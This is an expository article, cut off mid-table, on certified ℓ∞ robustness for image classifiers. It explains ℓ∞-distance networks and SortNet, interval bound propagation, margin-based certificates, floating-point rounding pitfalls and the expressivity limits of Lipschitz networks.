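# ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet: classifiers whose robustness certificate comes from their architecture

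## Certified robustness to small pixel changes, and two ways to obtain it

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's prediction for a given input will stay the same under every small change of a specified kind. For an ordinary neural network, computing this guarantee after training takes a lot of work and often fails. ℓ∞-distance networks and a later generalization called SortNet avoid most of that work because their units limit how fast any output can change. A single run on an image therefore gives both a prediction and a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

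An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In 2013 Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by altering their inputs. Szegedy and co-workers independently found that deep networks misclassify images that look identical to ones they classify correctly, and named the altered images adversarial examples. These findings led to the interest in guarantees. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance. Testing a network on randomly noisy images therefore reveals little about its worst case.

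### The threat model and the usual test settings

A guarantee needs a precise list of the changes it covers, which the field calls a threat model. The one that matters here rests on the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value among a vector's coordinates. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, and write x for the image and δ for the change. The attacker may add any δ with

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

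where ε is the radius. Every pixel may move, each in its own direction, but none by more than ε. The classifier is robust at x if x + δ gets the same class as x for every allowed δ.

The allowed images fill a box around the original. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so its box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and even those are too many to check one by one. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change single pixels by far more than ε, and an ℓ∞ certificate does not cover changes that large.

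Researchers in this area mostly report results on the same three datasets and five radii.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual ε | Brightness levels, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 25.5 and 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 2 and 8 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 1/255 | 1 |

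The MNIST radii are much larger than the others. They are feasible because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a digit stays legible even when pixel values change a lot.

At these radii, the boxes around MNIST or CIFAR-10 images of different classes do not overlap, so some function classifies every image in these datasets correctly across its whole box. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements showing that any two MNIST images of different classes differ by more than 0.738 in at least one pixel, and any two such CIFAR-10 images by more than 0.212. Two boxes of radius ε can only touch if the images differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, and 2ε is 0.6 for MNIST at the larger radius and about 0.063 for CIFAR-10. Whether training can find such a function that also works on new images is a much harder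 question.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a point in the box, computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that has left the box back to the edge of the box, and repeats. Finding a misclassified image proves that the network is not robust at x, but finding none does not prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed one.

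Even for a small network, an attack can miss an adversarial image that exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an MNIST "eight" attacked at ε = 0.1 with 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight, but exhaustive search found another image within the same ε that it classified as a two. Researchers have also repeatedly proposed defences that withstood the known attacks, and others then broke them with stronger or better-tuned ones.

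Adversarial training, which trains a network on the images that PGD finds, has held up better than most defenses, but the resulting network is still hard to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such a network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and it withstood AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, on 72.41% of test images. They then ran a leading verifier on the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it could not prove the network robust on any of them. Ten images are a small sample, and the network may well be robust on many of them, because a verifier running out of time does not show that the network is fragile.

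Three measures keep these things apart:

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly.
- *PGD accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and that also survive a PGD attack.
- *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof covers every change within radius ε.

A network's true robust accuracy can rarely be computed, but it lies between the certified accuracy and the PGD accuracy. In *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) reported a clean accuracy of 56.80%, a PGD accuracy of 37.46% and a certified accuracy of 33.30% for an early ℓ∞-distance network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The true robust accuracy of that network is therefore somewhere in a range of about four points. Their attack took 20 steps, while that of Gowal and colleagues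 took 200. A weaker attack leaves a higher PGD accuracy, so PGD figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Certified accuracy depends on the proof method, and a better method can raise it without any change to the network.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. A network that misclassifies a cat as a dog can have a valid certificate for "dog". Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions. Even so, a program that always answers "cat" is perfectly stable and scores 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, which are the baselines for judging any result.

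### Bounding an ordinary network: interval bound propagation

An ordinary network is made of linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. To prove that it is robust at x, one finds the smallest value, anywhere in the box, of the correct class's score minus a rival's score. If this minimum is positive for every rival, the prediction stays the same throughout the box. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. Complete verifiers, which search until they reach a proof or a counterexample, settle many cases in practice but need a time limit. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) allowed 1,000 seconds per image.

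Interval bound propagation (IBP) trades exactness for speed. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network, one layer at a time, using only the bounds from the layer before. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, write μ for the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r for their half-widths. The outgoing intervals have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to the two ends of each interval separately. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

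Take an input of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.5), with ε = 0.1. The pixels range over [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6]. Let the first layer compute a difference and a sum:

- h₁ = x₁ − x₂ has midpoint 0.1 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so its interval is [−0.1, 0.3]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 0.3].
- h₂ = x₁ + x₂ has midpoint 1.1 and half-width 0.2, so its interval is [0.9, 1.3]. The ReLU leaves it alone.

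Both pairs of bounds are exact. Suppose the next layer computes the score y = h₂ − h₁. IBP subtracts the largest h₁ from the smallest h₂ to get a lower bound of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the smallest h₁ from the largest h₂ to get an upper bound of 1.3 − 0 = 1.3. But h₂ equals 0.9 only when x₁ = 0.5, and h₁ equals 0.3 only when x₁ = 0.7, so no single image can produce both values. The true range of y is [0.8, 1.2]. If the rival class had a constant score of 0.7, the prediction would be safe over the entire box, but IBP would fail to certify it.

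The loss occurs because IBP ignores how the units depend on each other. Without the ReLU, y would equal (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, with x₁ cancelling out, and its true half-width would be 0.2. IBP takes the absolute values of the weights before it combines the layers, so nothing cancels and it gets 0.4. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) generalize this to networks of linear layers in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. For two layers, the true half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. They define tightness as the true half-width divided by the IBP half-width, which is 1/2 here, and prove that it falls exponentially with depth in randomly initialized linear networks. At each further layer, IBP starts with intervals that are already too wide and misses more cancellations.

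IBP therefore tends to prove very little about a network trained in the usual way. It became useful when networks were trained with it. Gowal and colleagues set the correct class's score to its lower bound and every other score to its upper bound, then trained the network to classify correctly using these worst-case scores. They mixed in the ordinary loss and raised ε slowly from zero, because training with the interval loss is otherwise unstable. The network adapts during training until its intervals become tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this reduced the share of test images without a prediction that was both correct and proved robust from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%.

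However, IBP is exact on two linear layers only if all the products of weights that connect a given input to a given output share a sign. Mao and colleagues show that if no weight is zero and the combined matrix W₂W₁ has d rows and d columns, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. With d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000. Such a network can represent far fewer functions, and they offer this as an explanation for why IBP training lowers clean accuracy. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP gives worse results, apparently because those bounds make the optimization harder.

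Newer methods therefore loosen the objective instead of tightening the bounds. SABR propagates a smaller box around a point found by an attack, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of an attack-based loss and the IBP loss. A complete verifier then certifies the trained network. The term "IBP-style training" covers all of these methods, from the pure interval loss to the mixtures. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes in its review of the field that most certified training is based on IBP.

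### Building a network that cannot change quickly

The alternative is to restrict the network before training, so that no analysis of its individual layers is necessary afterwards. The restriction concerns its Lipschitz constant, the most by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Write f(x) for the vector of class scores. Under the ℓ∞ norm, f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ L‖x − x′‖∞ for all inputs x and x′.

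Strictly, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. With L = 1 the network is 1-Lipschitz, so changing each pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε.

Nearly every feed-forward network has some finite L, but a useful value is hard to find. The easy method is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants, but the product is usually much too large. In the two-pixel example, each linear layer can double a change, so the product is 4, while the true constant is 2. In a deep network this overestimate compounds from layer to layer, much as it did with the intervals. But if every layer is 1-Lipschitz by construction, the product is 1 at any depth.

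The other quantity is the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x, y) = f_y(x) − max_{j ≠ y} f_j(x),

where y is now the correct class. A change within radius ε can lower the correct score by at most Lε and raise a rival by at most Lε, so the prediction holds whenever the margin exceeds 2Lε. Neither number is informative alone. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the margin by ten and L by ten, and the network is exactly as robust as before. Brau and colleagues give an example on a CIFAR-10 image, measured in Euclidean distance. An ordinary deep network had a margin of 10.2 there, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

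A 1-Lipschitz network cannot be steep anywhere, even in regions of the input space that contain no real images. Robustness on real images does not require so strict a constraint, and the constraint can reduce accuracy. For years, Lipschitz networks built from ordinary layers gave poor ℓ∞ certificates even on MNIST. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, works well for Euclidean perturbations but does not solve the problem for ℓ∞. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees, may need 100,000 copies per image, and cannot certify much beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d for an input with d coordinates.

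Bohang Zhang, Liwei Wang, Di He and co-authors, most of them at Peking University, designed the networks that made the Lipschitz approach competitive under ℓ∞. In their first paper, published in 2021, they replaced the usual weighted sum in each unit with the largest coordinate-wise gap between the input and a stored vector. Later that year they changed the training loss and raised the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%, and in 2022 they generalized the unit to SortNet, which reached 40.39%. IBP-style training has since overtaken these networks in most settings. In the comparison that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in only one of the five usual settings, CIFAR-10 at 8/255. According to Kaulen and colleagues, IBP-style training has barely improved at that radius since its early days.

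## Building an ℓ∞-distance network and certifying a prediction

In place of a weighted sum and an activation function such as the ReLU, an ℓ∞-distance neuron computes a distance. It has a stored vector w, as long as its input x, and a bias b, and it outputs

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

Training adjusts w and b. The output is lowest when x equals w and rises as x moves away from w, so a low value means a close match, whereas in an ordinary neuron a high value does. The maximum and the absolute values already make the neuron nonlinear, so no activation function follows it.

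An ℓ∞-distance net is a stack of layers. Every neuron in a layer takes the same input vector h, and neuron k outputs ‖h − w_k‖∞ + b_k, where w_k and b_k are its own parameters. These outputs form the input to the next layer, and the final layer has one output per class. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used five layers of 5,120 neurons and a final layer of ten. This network has about 121 million weights, and each run takes one subtraction per weight. Neurons can also take small patches of the image as input, as in a convolutional network, without changing the guarantee.

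There are two conventions for turning the last layer's outputs into class scores. In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of each output, so that the closest match gets the highest score. Their follow-up, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, uses the outputs as scores directly. Omitting the minus sign loses nothing, because a neuron can compute |h − C| − C, which equals −h whenever the constant C is at least as large as h. The proofs below work with either convention, but a program that loads a trained network and applies the wrong one will pick the class with the worst score.

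### Why the network is 1-Lipschitz

Take two inputs x and x′. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to w:

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − w‖∞.

Moving the last term to the left gives u(x) − u(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞, since the bias cancels. Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound on u(x′) − u(x). Together,

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞,

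so each neuron is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞.

For a layer, the ℓ∞ norm of the change in the output vector is the largest change among its neurons. No neuron changes by more than ‖x − x′‖∞, so neither does the largest, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz however many neurons it has. The Lipschitz constants of the layers multiply, and here every factor is 1, so

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞

for the vector f of class scores.

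The proof puts no condition on w or b, so the network stays 1-Lipschitz however training changes them. Lipschitz networks built from linear layers need a condition on their weights, because a matrix with large entries magnifies changes in its input. GroupSort, an earlier design that alternates linear layers with sorting, has to project its weight matrices back into the allowed range during training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this slow step is the main reason GroupSort did much worse than their network on MNIST.

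### From the margin to a certified radius

The margin test from the previous section now applies with L = 1. A perturbation of size at most ε can lower the top score by at most ε and raise any other score by at most ε, so the prediction holds whenever the margin exceeds 2ε. The inequality is strict because the two scores could tie at equality. Half the margin is therefore a certified radius. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the margin must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063.

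In deployment, the true class is unknown, so the margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, and it certifies the network's prediction whether or not it is correct. To measure certified accuracy, one instead uses the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which is negative for a misclassified image. Because this margin gives a certified radius for each correctly classified image, a single pass over the test set yields the certified accuracy at every ε, whereas IBP needs a new computation for each ε.

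### A network with two stored points

Let the input have two pixels, and store one example of each class: (0, 1) for class A and (1, 0) for class B. The first layer has two neurons, with these points as their vectors and zero bias. For the input x = (0.2, 0.7) they output

- distance to A: max(|0.2 − 0|, |0.7 − 1|) = max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3
- distance to B: max(|0.2 − 1|, |0.7 − 0|) = max(0.8, 0.7) = 0.8

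The second layer has to turn these distances into scores, with the closer class on top. Give its class-A neuron the vector (4, 0), its class-B neuron the vector (0, 4), and both the bias −4:

- score of A: max(|0.3 − 4|, |0.8 − 0|) − 4 = 3.7 − 4 = −0.3
- score of B: max(|0.3 − 0|, |0.8 − 4|) − 4 = 3.2 − 4 = −0.8

The 4 makes one distance the largest, so that each score depends only on its own class, and it also reverses the sign. Under the first paper's convention, the first layer alone would be enough, since negating 0.3 and 0.8 gives the same scores. The same pattern works for any number of stored examples and produces a nearest-neighbour classifier.

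The network predicts A with a margin of −0.3 − (−0.8) = 0.5, so the certified radius is half of that, 0.25. Raising the first pixel by 0.25 and lowering the second by 0.25 gives (0.45, 0.45), where both distances are 0.55, both scores are −0.55, and the classes tie. A slightly larger change, to (0.46, 0.44), gives −0.56 for A and −0.54 for B, and the prediction flips. No radius above 0.25 would be valid, so the certificate is exact here.

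The certificate is exact for every input in the unit square. The network predicts A when the second pixel is brighter than the first and B when it is darker, and the margin always equals the difference between the two pixels. An attacker who makes the pixels equal by moving both towards each other needs to move each by half that difference.

### Why the certificate can be loose

Half the margin is a lower bound on the true radius, and a small change to the example makes that bound loose. The input is still (0.2, 0.7), but the stored points are (0, 0) for class A and (1, 0) for class B. The network has a single layer with the minus-sign convention, and the B neuron has a bias of 0.05. The distances are 0.7 and 0.8, the scores are −0.7 and −0.85, and the margin of 0.15 certifies a radius of 0.075.

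The true radius is 0.325, more than four times the certified radius. At first, raising both pixels lowers A's score and raises B's at the full rate, because the second pixel sets the distance to A and the first sets the distance to B. After a change of 0.05, at (0.25, 0.75), both distances equal 0.75. From then on the second pixel sets both distances, so raising it further lowers both scores equally and the margin stays at 0.05. To make B win, the attacker has to raise the first pixel from 0.2 to past 0.525 and lower the second well below it.

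Something similar happens in large networks. A maximum depends on only one of its entries at a time, so for very small changes each neuron follows a single input. Tracing these inputs back through the layers shows that each class score depends on a single pixel and changes at the same rate as that pixel. If the top two scores depend on different pixels, a perturbation can initially reduce the margin by 2 for every unit of change. The certificate applies this worst-case rate until the margin reaches zero. As the pixels change further, however, other entries become the maxima, and the two scores may start to move together.

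Since the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the PGD accuracy, the gap between those two limits how many robust images the margin test can miss. For the networks in their follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps and found these values, in per cent:

| Setting | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.03 | 97.95 | 0.08 |
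| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 94.73 | 93.20 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 41.84 | 40.06 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 32.73 | 29.04 | 3.69 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a perfect verifier could therefore raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 1.78 points. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens with ε, as one would expect if the network's outputs can change at the worst-case rate near the image but only more slowly further away. Some of the gap may also be due to attacks that missed an adversarial image.

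Training also affects how loose the certificate is. With the original loss, the same architecture had a gap on CIFAR-10 of about four points at 8/255, as mentioned earlier, and 6.74 points at 16/255. The attacks were shorter, at 20 steps, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

All these figures count images at a fixed ε. They do not measure how far a single image's certified radius falls below its true radius, and that gap could be large for an image that passes the test easily.

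### Why other distances give no such guarantee

The triangle inequality holds for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 1, where

‖x − w‖p = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

The output of a single neuron with ℓp distance never changes by more than ‖x − x′‖p, but the proof fails for a whole layer. If each of n neurons changes its output by t, the ℓ∞ norm of the layer's change is t, but its ℓp norm is n^(1/p) · t. The next layer receives a larger change than the first one did, and the growth repeats at every layer.

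Measuring everything in ℓ∞ does not help, because even a single neuron's output can then change by more than its input. For example, with p = 2 and w = (0, 0), moving the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) changes each pixel by 0.1 but raises the Euclidean distance from 0.707 to 0.849, a change of 0.141. With d inputs, a neuron can amplify the change by a factor of up to d^(1/p), and L layers of that width can amplify it by up to d^(L/p). The factor shrinks to 1 only as p goes to infinity.

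*AdderNet* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the case p = 1. It replaces the multiplications in convolutional networks with additions, which need less energy. Each unit outputs −Σᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ|, the negative of the ℓ1 distance. This output can change by as much as the sum of the changes in the unit's inputs, whereas the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron can change by no more than the largest of them. A unit that covers a 3 by 3 patch in 512 channels has 4,608 inputs, so if each of them moves by ε, the output can move by 4,608ε.

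AdderNet also relies on batch normalization, which shifts each layer's outputs to a standard average and rescales them to a standard spread. The rescaling changes the Lipschitz constant by a factor that depends on the training data and on learned parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that even without batch normalization, AdderNet would have no guarantee against ℓ1 changes either, for the reason given above. *Universal Adder Neural Networks* (2021) also distinguishes the ℓ∞ design, meant for certified robustness, from the ℓ1 design, meant for saving energy.

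Attacks confirm that an ordinary AdderNet is not robust. Dong, Wang and colleagues trained two of them on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with seven PGD steps at 8/255 (*Towards Stable and Robust AdderNets*, 2021). The smaller network's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 0.00%, and the larger one's from 92.48% to 0.11%.

They then normalized the weights and changed how the network makes predictions, and the larger network kept 59.74% accuracy under the same attack. This is well above the PGD accuracy of any ℓ∞-distance net on CIFAR-10 at this radius, but the results are not comparable. The method uses averages over the current batch of test images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. The seven-step attack is also weak, and the accuracy is not certified.

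### Checks before trusting a certificate

The margin test returns a number for almost any network, but that number is a valid radius only if the network matches the one in the proof. Most of the mistakes below change clean accuracy little or not at all, so they are easy to miss.

Training uses ℓp neurons and gradually raises p, so a saved network may still have a finite p. Zhang and colleagues raised p to 1,000, then set it to infinity for the last 50 epochs (passes over the training data). At p = 1,000, the formula above bounds their CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz constant at about 1.05, so half the margin could overstate the radius by 5%. At p = 8, where training starts, the bound is 568, so the margin certifies practically nothing.

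**Scaling layers.** Batch normalization divides by a standard deviation, and dividing by 0.1 makes every change ten times larger. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the mean subtraction. At test time they subtract averages stored during training, which act as ordinary biases. Averages over the test batch would break the guarantee because they change with the input. A shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output also breaks it, since the sum of two 1-Lipschitz functions can change by twice as much as its input.

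In the follow-up paper, the training loss multiplies all class scores by a learned number s. Leaving s in place during certification multiplies every certified radius by s, so one has to remove it after training or divide the margin by it. This error is easy to overlook because scaling the scores does not change which one is highest, and so does not affect accuracy.

**Input normalization.** Image pipelines often subtract the average pixel value of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation σ. The network is then 1-Lipschitz in the normalized values, so the certified radius must be multiplied by σ to convert it to pixel units. If σ = 0.25 and the margin is 0.1, half the margin gives a radius of 0.05 in normalized units but only 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 in pixel units, which is too small to certify the prediction at ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031. If σ differs between channels, the smallest σ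 gives the safe radius.

The units of ε also matter when comparing papers. For example, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a radius of 0.1 in standardized units for a particle-physics dataset, which can't be compared directly with pixel radii.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round floating-point numbers. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the program that runs is not a Lipschitz function. Murray tested the effect of rounding on ordinary ReLU networks with Euclidean certificates. Three normally trained networks had false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among real 8-bit images found none at the usual radii.

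The result was different when Murray tampered with the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in practice it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Of the 9,549 certified test images, 24 now had a false certificate, although accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

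*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example within the certified radius of an unaltered test image. This is consistent with Murray's search, because an image's certified radius is the largest value that passes the test and so leaves no margin for rounding error, while most images pass at a fixed ε with some margin. To fix this, the paper proposes computing the certificate with interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number.

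Murray instead adds two error terms to the margin test, one for rounding at the original image and one for rounding anywhere within the radius. An ℓ∞ version of that method is still future work, but a rough bound for ℓ∞-distance nets is easy to derive. Each neuron rounds only when it subtracts and when it adds the bias, because absolute values and maxima are exact. Later layers are 1-Lipschitz, so they don't amplify earlier errors, and the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each layer.

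In standard 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes a number by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. With six layers and no value above 20, each score is off by at most 12 × 20 × 6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The comparison involves two scores at two images, so the margin should exceed 2ε by four times that amount, roughly 0.00006. This is negligible next to the 0.063 margin required for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

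In 16-bit arithmetic, the same calculation gives an allowance of about 0.47, far more than 0.063. The plain margin test is therefore unsuitable for certifying a network that runs in 16-bit arithmetic. Weights from an untrusted source also need checking for very large values, because with a bias of one million, a single 32-bit rounding error can reach about 0.03.

A simple experiment catches many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues used PGD to search for the change of at most 1/255 per pixel that moves a class score the most, then divided the score's movement by 1/255. In a correctly built network, this ratio cannot exceed 1, apart from rounding error. A larger ratio, or a successful attack on a certified image, proves that something in the program breaks the guarantee. The experiment can still miss errors, because PGD may not find the change that moves the score the most.

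## Checking what the architecture can represent

A certificate is only useful if the network can also classify well. Requiring every layer to be 1-Lipschitz prevents the network from representing some functions, and the choice of units determines which ones. The most obvious design keeps ordinary linear layers but limits the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix to a sum of at most 1. Its activation functions, such as ReLU, are also 1-Lipschitz and act on one number at a time. Such a standard Lipschitz network has the same margin certificate as an ℓ∞-distance net, but Zhang and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that no network of this kind, however large, can closely approximate even the maximum of two numbers.

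### Why limiting the weights fails

Suppose a unit outputs σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), with |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1. Its output changes by at most |w₁| when the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and by at most |w₂| when the input moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so the two changes total at most 1. For max(x₁, x₂), each move changes the output by 1, for a total of 2, so the unit cannot represent this function.

More layers do not help. Suppose that unit i of some layer changes by aᵢ on the first move and by cᵢ on the second, with aᵢ + cᵢ ≤ 1. A unit in the next layer changes by at most Σ|wᵢ|aᵢ on the first move and Σ|wᵢ|cᵢ on the second. The total is at most Σ|wᵢ|(aᵢ + cᵢ), which is again at most 1. The output f of the whole network therefore satisfies

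|f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)| + |f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)| ≤ 1.

On one of the moves, f changes by at most 1/2 while the maximum changes by 1. The errors at the two ends of that move add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. The linear function (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4 is within 1/4 of the maximum everywhere on the unit square, so the bound is the best possible.

With d inputs, there are d such moves, and the changes still add up to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to every order statistic, that is, to the k-th largest entry of a vector for any k. All order statistics are 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. Yet for every standard Lipschitz network there is a point in the unit cube where its error is at least

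1/2 − 1/(2d).

For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, this is 0.4994. A program that always outputs 1/2 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

The proof assumes only that the activation function is 1-Lipschitz. Anil, Lucas and Grosse had earlier blamed activations like the ReLU, whose flat part shrinks gradients, but the proof also covers |x|, which does not have that problem. Others had found an activation with three linear pieces that is sufficient for every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, and had asked whether it is also sufficient for functions of more variables. The proof shows that it is not, even for two variables.

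This is a worst-case result, and the average error can be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues show that the error is at least 1/20 throughout some cube with sides of at least 1/10, but such a cube may fill only 10⁻ᵈ of the unit cube's volume. The maximum of 784 pixel values drawn uniformly at random is nearly always close to 1, so a constant output of 1 approximates it well.

### What this means for a classifier

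A symmetric Boolean function classifies a vector of zeros and ones using only the number of ones. Examples are OR (whether any entry is 1), AND (whether every entry is 1), parity and majority. Any two different binary vectors are exactly 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has a margin of 1 on every point and certifies a radius of 1/2.

For every non-constant symmetric Boolean function, Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network certifies all points at a radius above 1/(2d). For OR, the dataset consists of the zero vector, in class 0, and the d vectors with a single one, in class 1. The changes in each class score add up to at most 1 over the d moves from the zero vector to the other vectors, so the two scores together change by at most 2/d in at least one move. The margins at the two ends of that move add up to at most 2/d, so one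 of them is at most 1/d, and the certified radius there, which is half the margin, is at most 1/(2d).

For d = 784, the limit is about 0.0006, less than a hundredth of the smaller of the two radii commonly used for MNIST. The limit is exact, because a single layer that averages the inputs and applies a suitable zigzag activation reaches it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor results of standard Lipschitz networks on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not limit the radius on MNIST. A single pixel decides the class in the OR dataset. Digits of different classes usually differ in many pixels, so a weighted average of those pixels can change substantially between classes.

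The theorem also depends on how one bounds the Lipschitz constant. The ordinary ReLU network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes max(x₁, x₂) and is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, but it is not a standard Lipschitz network because the absolute values of the weights inside the ReLU, 1 and −1, sum to 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a method that bounds the whole network at once could avoid the limit, but its certificates would take more computation.

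### GroupSort and MaxMin

Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced GroupSort in 2019. It is applied between linear layers, where it divides the outputs of the previous layer into groups and sorts each group in descending order. If a group is at least as large as the input, the network can output any order statistic directly. Sorting large groups is slow and makes training harder, so in practice people use MaxMin, which sorts pairs.

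A pair contains less information. The maximum of two units can follow one of them on some moves and the other on the rest, so its changes can add up to twice as much as those of a single unit. Each MaxMin layer therefore at most doubles the total. A network with M linear layers has M − 1 MaxMin layers between them, and its error on any order statistic is somewhere at least

1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

For d = 784 and M = 4, which Zhang and colleagues say is the greatest depth used in earlier work, the approximation error is at least 0.495. With ten layers it is still at least 0.17, so a good approximation needs at least eleven. A number of layers proportional to log d is also enough, because known sorting circuits of that depth work by comparing and swapping pairs of values, and a pair of MaxMin units can do the same.

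To represent arbitrary Boolean functions of d variables, a MaxMin network needs depth that grows in proportion to d. Zhang and colleagues show that if a MaxMin network fits a set of zero-one inputs, then so does one of the same shape in which each linear unit copies or negates a single input, or outputs a constant. This network is a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates with negations. A circuit with one output and M layers of such gates has at most 2^(M+1) − 1 gates, while Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2ᵈ/d gates, so M must grow linearly with d.

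The MNIST results fit this analysis. At ε = 0.3, a MaxMin network had a clean accuracy of 97.0%, a PGD accuracy of 34.0% and a certified accuracy of 2.0%, while the first ℓ∞-distance net had a certified accuracy of 92.64%. At ε = 0.1, certified accuracy was 79.0% for the MaxMin network and 97.73% for the ℓ∞-distance net. The low PGD accuracy shows that the MaxMin network really was fragile at ε = 0.3. Its depth could explain this, but the slow projection step mentioned earlier may also have contributed, and these results do not separate the two explanations.

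### What one ℓ∞-distance neuron can compute

An ℓ∞-distance neuron avoids the limit on total change because any input that becomes the largest term affects the output at the full rate. With suitable parameters it computes an ordinary maximum. The construction in the first paper by Zhang and colleagues assumes that no input exceeds some constant C in absolute value. A stored value of −2C or 2C then makes the chosen input's term larger than all the terms with a stored value of 0, and a bias of −2C removes the offset. With C = 1 and the input (0.2, 0.7):

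| Function | Stored vector w | Bias b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy x₁ | (−2, 0) | −2 | max(2.2, 0.7) − 2 = 0.2 |
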